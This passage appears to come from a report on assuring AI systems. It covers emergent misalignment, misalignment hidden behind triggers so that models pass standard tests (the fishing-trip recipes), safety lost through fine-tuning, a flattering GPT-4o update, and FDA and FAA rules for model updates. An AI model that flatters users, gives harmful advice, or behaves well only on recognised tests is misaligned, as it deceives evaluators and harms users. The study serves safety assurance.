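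For comparison, they fine-tuned models on similar insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. These models did not show broad misalignment on the original tests, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code.

Others have since repeated the main result. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better aligned:

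| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also lost points after training on secure code, so some of their decline comes from fine-tuning in general. None of the four models did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test after training on insecure code, so a developer who ran only that test would have noticed nothing wrong.

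The effect isn't limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports it in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect.

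The leading explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning sounds more like a malicious person than a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on such code makes the model more like one in general. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o's activations. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

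Costa and Vicente think the model also gets worse at keeping its characters distinct. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about morality in the roles of 100 different people. It gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona pattern sometimes revealed misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. An assessor could use either method as an early warning, but only after somebody had discovered the effect and decided to look for it.

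### Clean tests, hidden triggers

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples, after which their tests no longer detected misalignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such training can hide the misalignment. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained something resembling the coding tasks.

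Mixing harmless examples into the training data had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when the instructions told it to format its answers as Python code. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational comparison data from the original experiment also became misaligned when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

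In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Suppose that one in 1,000 real conversations is about fishing (an invented figure) and that the model misbehaves in 8.7% of those. Its overall failure rate is then about one in 11,500, so it has a 77% chance of passing 2,995 randomly chosen tests. Passing them would support the true claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but not the claim that it has no hidden harmful behaviour, which is false in this case.

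Emergent misalignment is therefore mainly a problem for listing hazards. The maker of a coding assistant would list insecure code and deleted files, and test for both. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have thought to check whether training on bad code affected the model's advice to bored people. Now that researchers know about this effect, they can check for it with eight questions. But nobody would have known to ask Dubiński and colleagues' question about the fishing trip without knowing what was in the training data. Testers can use records of how a developer built the model to decide what to check.

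### Hazards that nobody has listed

Unlisted hazards remain after any finite search, in conventional systems as well as in AI. The designers of the 737 MAX missed a hazard, and regulators still approve aircraft. Unlisted hazards therefore don't establish that emergence makes assurance impossible, as some may argue. AI differs in degree, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, while a pump has few.

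Assessors can still put an upper limit on how often hazards they haven't identified cause serious harm. They can draw a random sample of real uses and have people look for any serious harm, whether or not it is on the list. If they find none in 3,000 uses, the 3/*p* rule puts the combined rate of all serious harms below about one in 1,000. This requires the usual sampling conditions and reviewers who can recognise a harm they weren't expecting. A reviewer who knows nothing about security, for example, would pass insecure code that runs correctly.

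Like all outside testing, this can't support a claim of one failure in a billion. For claims that strict, assessors have to argue from the design that their list omits few serious hazards. They can't make most of that argument when the system is opaque, so unlisted hazards are a much greater obstacle to the strictest claims about a large model than to similar claims about a pump.

Designers can also limit the damage from causes that nobody foresaw. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship could sink. Similarly, the payment limit blocks large payments whatever made the model attempt them. But advice to rob a bank goes straight to the user. A filter could screen the model's answers first, but whoever decided what it should block would be working from the same incomplete list.

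## Learning and updates after approval

After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, earlier tests of GPT-4o were no longer good evidence about the resulting model. A test result applies to one version of a system under one set of conditions. If either changes, someone has to show that the result still applies. Most deployed AI doesn't learn in use, though people often say that AI can't be assured because it never stops learning. Its makers do change it often, as the makers of ordinary software do.

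### Following one change through a safety case

Suppose an infusion pump's low-battery alarm comes late on worn batteries, so the maker lowers the ten-line rule's factor for them from 0.8 to 0.7. An assessor can follow the consequences in three steps:

1. Find what changed. Comparing the two versions of the code shows that one number differs, and the software uses it only for old batteries.
2. Find the claims that relied on it. The main one is that the alarm starts 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out. The claim that ten minutes gives a nurse enough time doesn't depend on the software. The claim that staff will notice the alarm might, if the alarm now starts too early.
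3. Renew the evidence for those claims. The maker has to repeat the timing tests on old batteries, under a range of loads, and redo the analysis of how accurate the estimate is for them. The results for newer batteries still stand.

The saving can be large. Let *s* be the share of uses that the change can affect, and *b* the rate of failures per use that the claim leaves room for among them. By the 3/*p* rule, the maker needs about

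3*s*/*b*

tests without a failure, all drawn from the affected uses. Suppose the claim is fewer than one late alarm in 1,000 uses, and earlier tests showed that newer batteries account for fewer than one in 2,000. That leaves *b* = 0.0005. If 5% of uses involve old batteries, 300 tests are enough. (The two results each have 95% confidence, so together they have at least 90%.)

If the maker had retrained the 41-number network instead, the old results would no longer count, and it would need about 3,000 new tests.

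The smaller figure depends on showing that the change is confined to old batteries. In modular code, a reviewer can list the other parts that use the altered value, though the change can still spread in less obvious ways, such as by delaying another task. Nobody can make such a list for a retrained network. Not having one matters less when a complete retest takes little effort, as it does for the 41-number network.

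### Fixed weights in a changing product

Lee and colleagues overstate both sides of their contrast between aircraft software, which they describe as frozen after certification, and AI systems, which they say "evolve continuously" through fine-tuning, retraining, new data, combined models and wider access to tools. Boeing rewrote the 737 MAX's flight-control software after the crashes, and the FAA approved the new version in 2020. A person or company makes each of the listed changes to AI systems at a particular time, so somebody could stop and test first.

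The weights of a typical deployed model stay the same until someone replaces them, but the product around the model can change in other ways:

| Change | Do the weights change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes | A supplier moves its customers to a newer model |
| Further training | Yes | A clinic fine-tunes a model on its own letters |
| New instructions | No | A developer edits the hidden text that the model reads before each message |
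| New tools | No | A chatbot gains the ability to search the web |
| Stored memory | No | A chatbot notes that a user is a nurse, and later answers questions about doses more freely |
| Learning in service | Yes | A system that recommends videos adjusts its weights after users' clicks |

Changes that don't alter a model's weights can still have serious effects. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update to the surrounding code, which had been active for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

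Memory is hard to assess because it differs from user to user and grows without a new release. But it is still a kind of input, so testers can give the system the sorts of memories that real users build up, and the maker can limit what the system stores.

### "Learned" and "learning" AI

The FAA plans to treat learned AI, which stays fixed in service, differently from learning AI. It expects to assess learned AI as part of the aircraft's design. A company may collect data in flight, retrain the system and release an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often companies can update, and wants assurance methods proportionate to the revision.

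For learning AI, it says that nobody can qualify each version, so assurance has to cover the learning itself. It treats this as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be necessary, such as ones that require active monitoring or repeated certification. European regulators' proposed rules go further and would bar AI systems from learning in service.

How hard learning is to assure depends on how much of the system can change. Suppose the pump learns its own replacement for the 0.8 by watching its battery run down. Let *c* be the fraction of charge that the battery really holds, and *f* the fraction that the pump has learned. The rule sounds the alarm at an estimated 12 minutes, so under a steady load the true time left is

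12*c*/*f* minutes.

This stays between 10 and 15 minutes as long as *f* is between 0.8*c* and 1.2*c*. The maker has to show that the learned value stays within 20% of the true one, but doesn't have to approve every value the pump might learn. Ordinary code can reject values that are plainly impossible. A large network that adjusts all its weights while in use has no comparable check, because nobody can say which combinations of weights are safe.

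### Approving changes in advance

A maker of medical devices generally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker obtain that authorisation for specified changes in advance. The current guidance on plans for AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and asks for three things:

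- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their effects, including new risks

Under the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, the plan should contain a small number of specific changes, each linked to a test with a pass mark set in advance. The plan must also say what will trigger retraining, how the maker will keep test data away from the people training the model, and how it will tell users about an update. If a change fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record it and not release the change.

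One of its invented examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original's. If the new version passes testing, the maker can release it without a new submission. In a variation, the retrained software also predicts instability before it starts. The maker can't claim this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

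The guidance calls for tests against both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall by ten points over ten updates, even though each update passed its test.

Repeated testing also gives a bad update more chances to pass by luck. Under the 3/*p* rule, a version that barely misses the target has a 5% chance of passing. If a maker tries 20 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The FDA limits this by allowing a repeat test only when the maker can trace the failure to something outside the plan.

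The agency is more open than the FAA to systems that learn in service. It will consider plans for software that updates itself, even continuously, and suggests that makers set boundaries on these updates. Makers can propose different changes for different hospitals, so two copies of the same product may need separate evidence.

Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared Proscia's software together with a change control plan in August 2026. Laboratories use the software to make diagnoses from digital images of tissue. The FDA points out that the law behind such plans applies to all types of device, not only software or AI, so having a plan does not show that a device learns.

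These plans suit changes that a maker can describe and test, such as fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. They don't suit a general improvement to a language model, because nobody could set a passing standard for everything that might get worse.

### How much safety can change

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the share of replies that received the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Llama 2.

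Those models are old, and results for newer ones vary. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, training on secure code lowered Qwen3's alignment score but not GPT-4.1's. A developer therefore can't assume that harmless fine-tuning preserves safety or that it damages it, and has to test the fine-tuned model.

Replacing a model with a newer version can shift its behaviour in either direction. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 directly answered 21 in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8, though a difference that small could be chance. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily ignore those marks, but a product that ran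 the code automatically would have stopped working.

Retesting helps only if the tests cover what changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later. By OpenAI's account, the new version had done well in its standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

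### Building on another company's model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not learn that the model has changed until customers complain. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The options the FDA is considering range from having the device maker document a change internally to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

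The maker first has to know that the model has changed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists contracts and technical controls among the possible mechanisms. A contract can require notice and a period in which the old version stays available. A technical control might send the model a fixed set of questions every day and flag any shift in the answers. This is less reliable if replies vary even when the model hasn't changed, and it would miss changes that the questions don't cover.

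The FDA also asks about voluntary "master files", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to. This would help a small company that has no access to the model's internals. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A file about one version would also provide little information about its replacement.

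That responsibility makes sense because the product's instructions, tools and filters affect what the model does. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, the approach under discussion would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, not the model alone. A supplier's report that its new model is safer is therefore weak evidence that a product using that model remains safe.

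The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger, with clinicians reviewing a sample of outputs, for example. This could work poorly for rare failures. Suppose an update makes a device fail once in 1,000 uses, and clinicians review one use in 100. On average, they will see the first failure after 100,000 uses, by which time about 100 patients will have received a bad answer.

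None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Frozen releases and automatic retests

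Ordinary software has the same problem with updates. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The main program had not changed. CrowdStrike released new versions of it in stages but sent data files to everyone at once. A developer who tests new models carefully but edits the hidden instructions without testing makes a similar mistake.

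The usual remedies work for AI too. Version control records exactly which weights, instructions, tools and settings make up each release. If the maker then freezes the release, test results and operating experience apply to a known system. Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm if the update is bad, and keeping the old version lets the maker go back to it.

These remedies remove most of the obstacle for modest claims. If a program can mark the answers reliably, the maker can rerun 3,000 quick tests on every release. A claim of one failure in a million needs 3 million tests. At five seconds an answer, these would take one copy of the system 174 days, or a thousand copies about four hours. Finding that many representative cases and marking the answers accurately enough is likely to be harder than running the tests.

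Retesting is not enough to support claims near one failure in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers can analyse what changed and argue that the rest of the evidence still holds, but they can't make that argument after retraining a large network. Freezing the network would at least let operating experience build up on one version, but engineers would still lack an analysis of the design.

A maker also cannot always keep a release unchanged. It may have to fix a security flaw, the conditions of use may change, or the supplier may retire the model. A maker that runs its own copy of an open model avoids the problem of retirement, but one that rents a model needs to know how long the supplier will keep the tested version available and whether it can finish testing the replacement before then.
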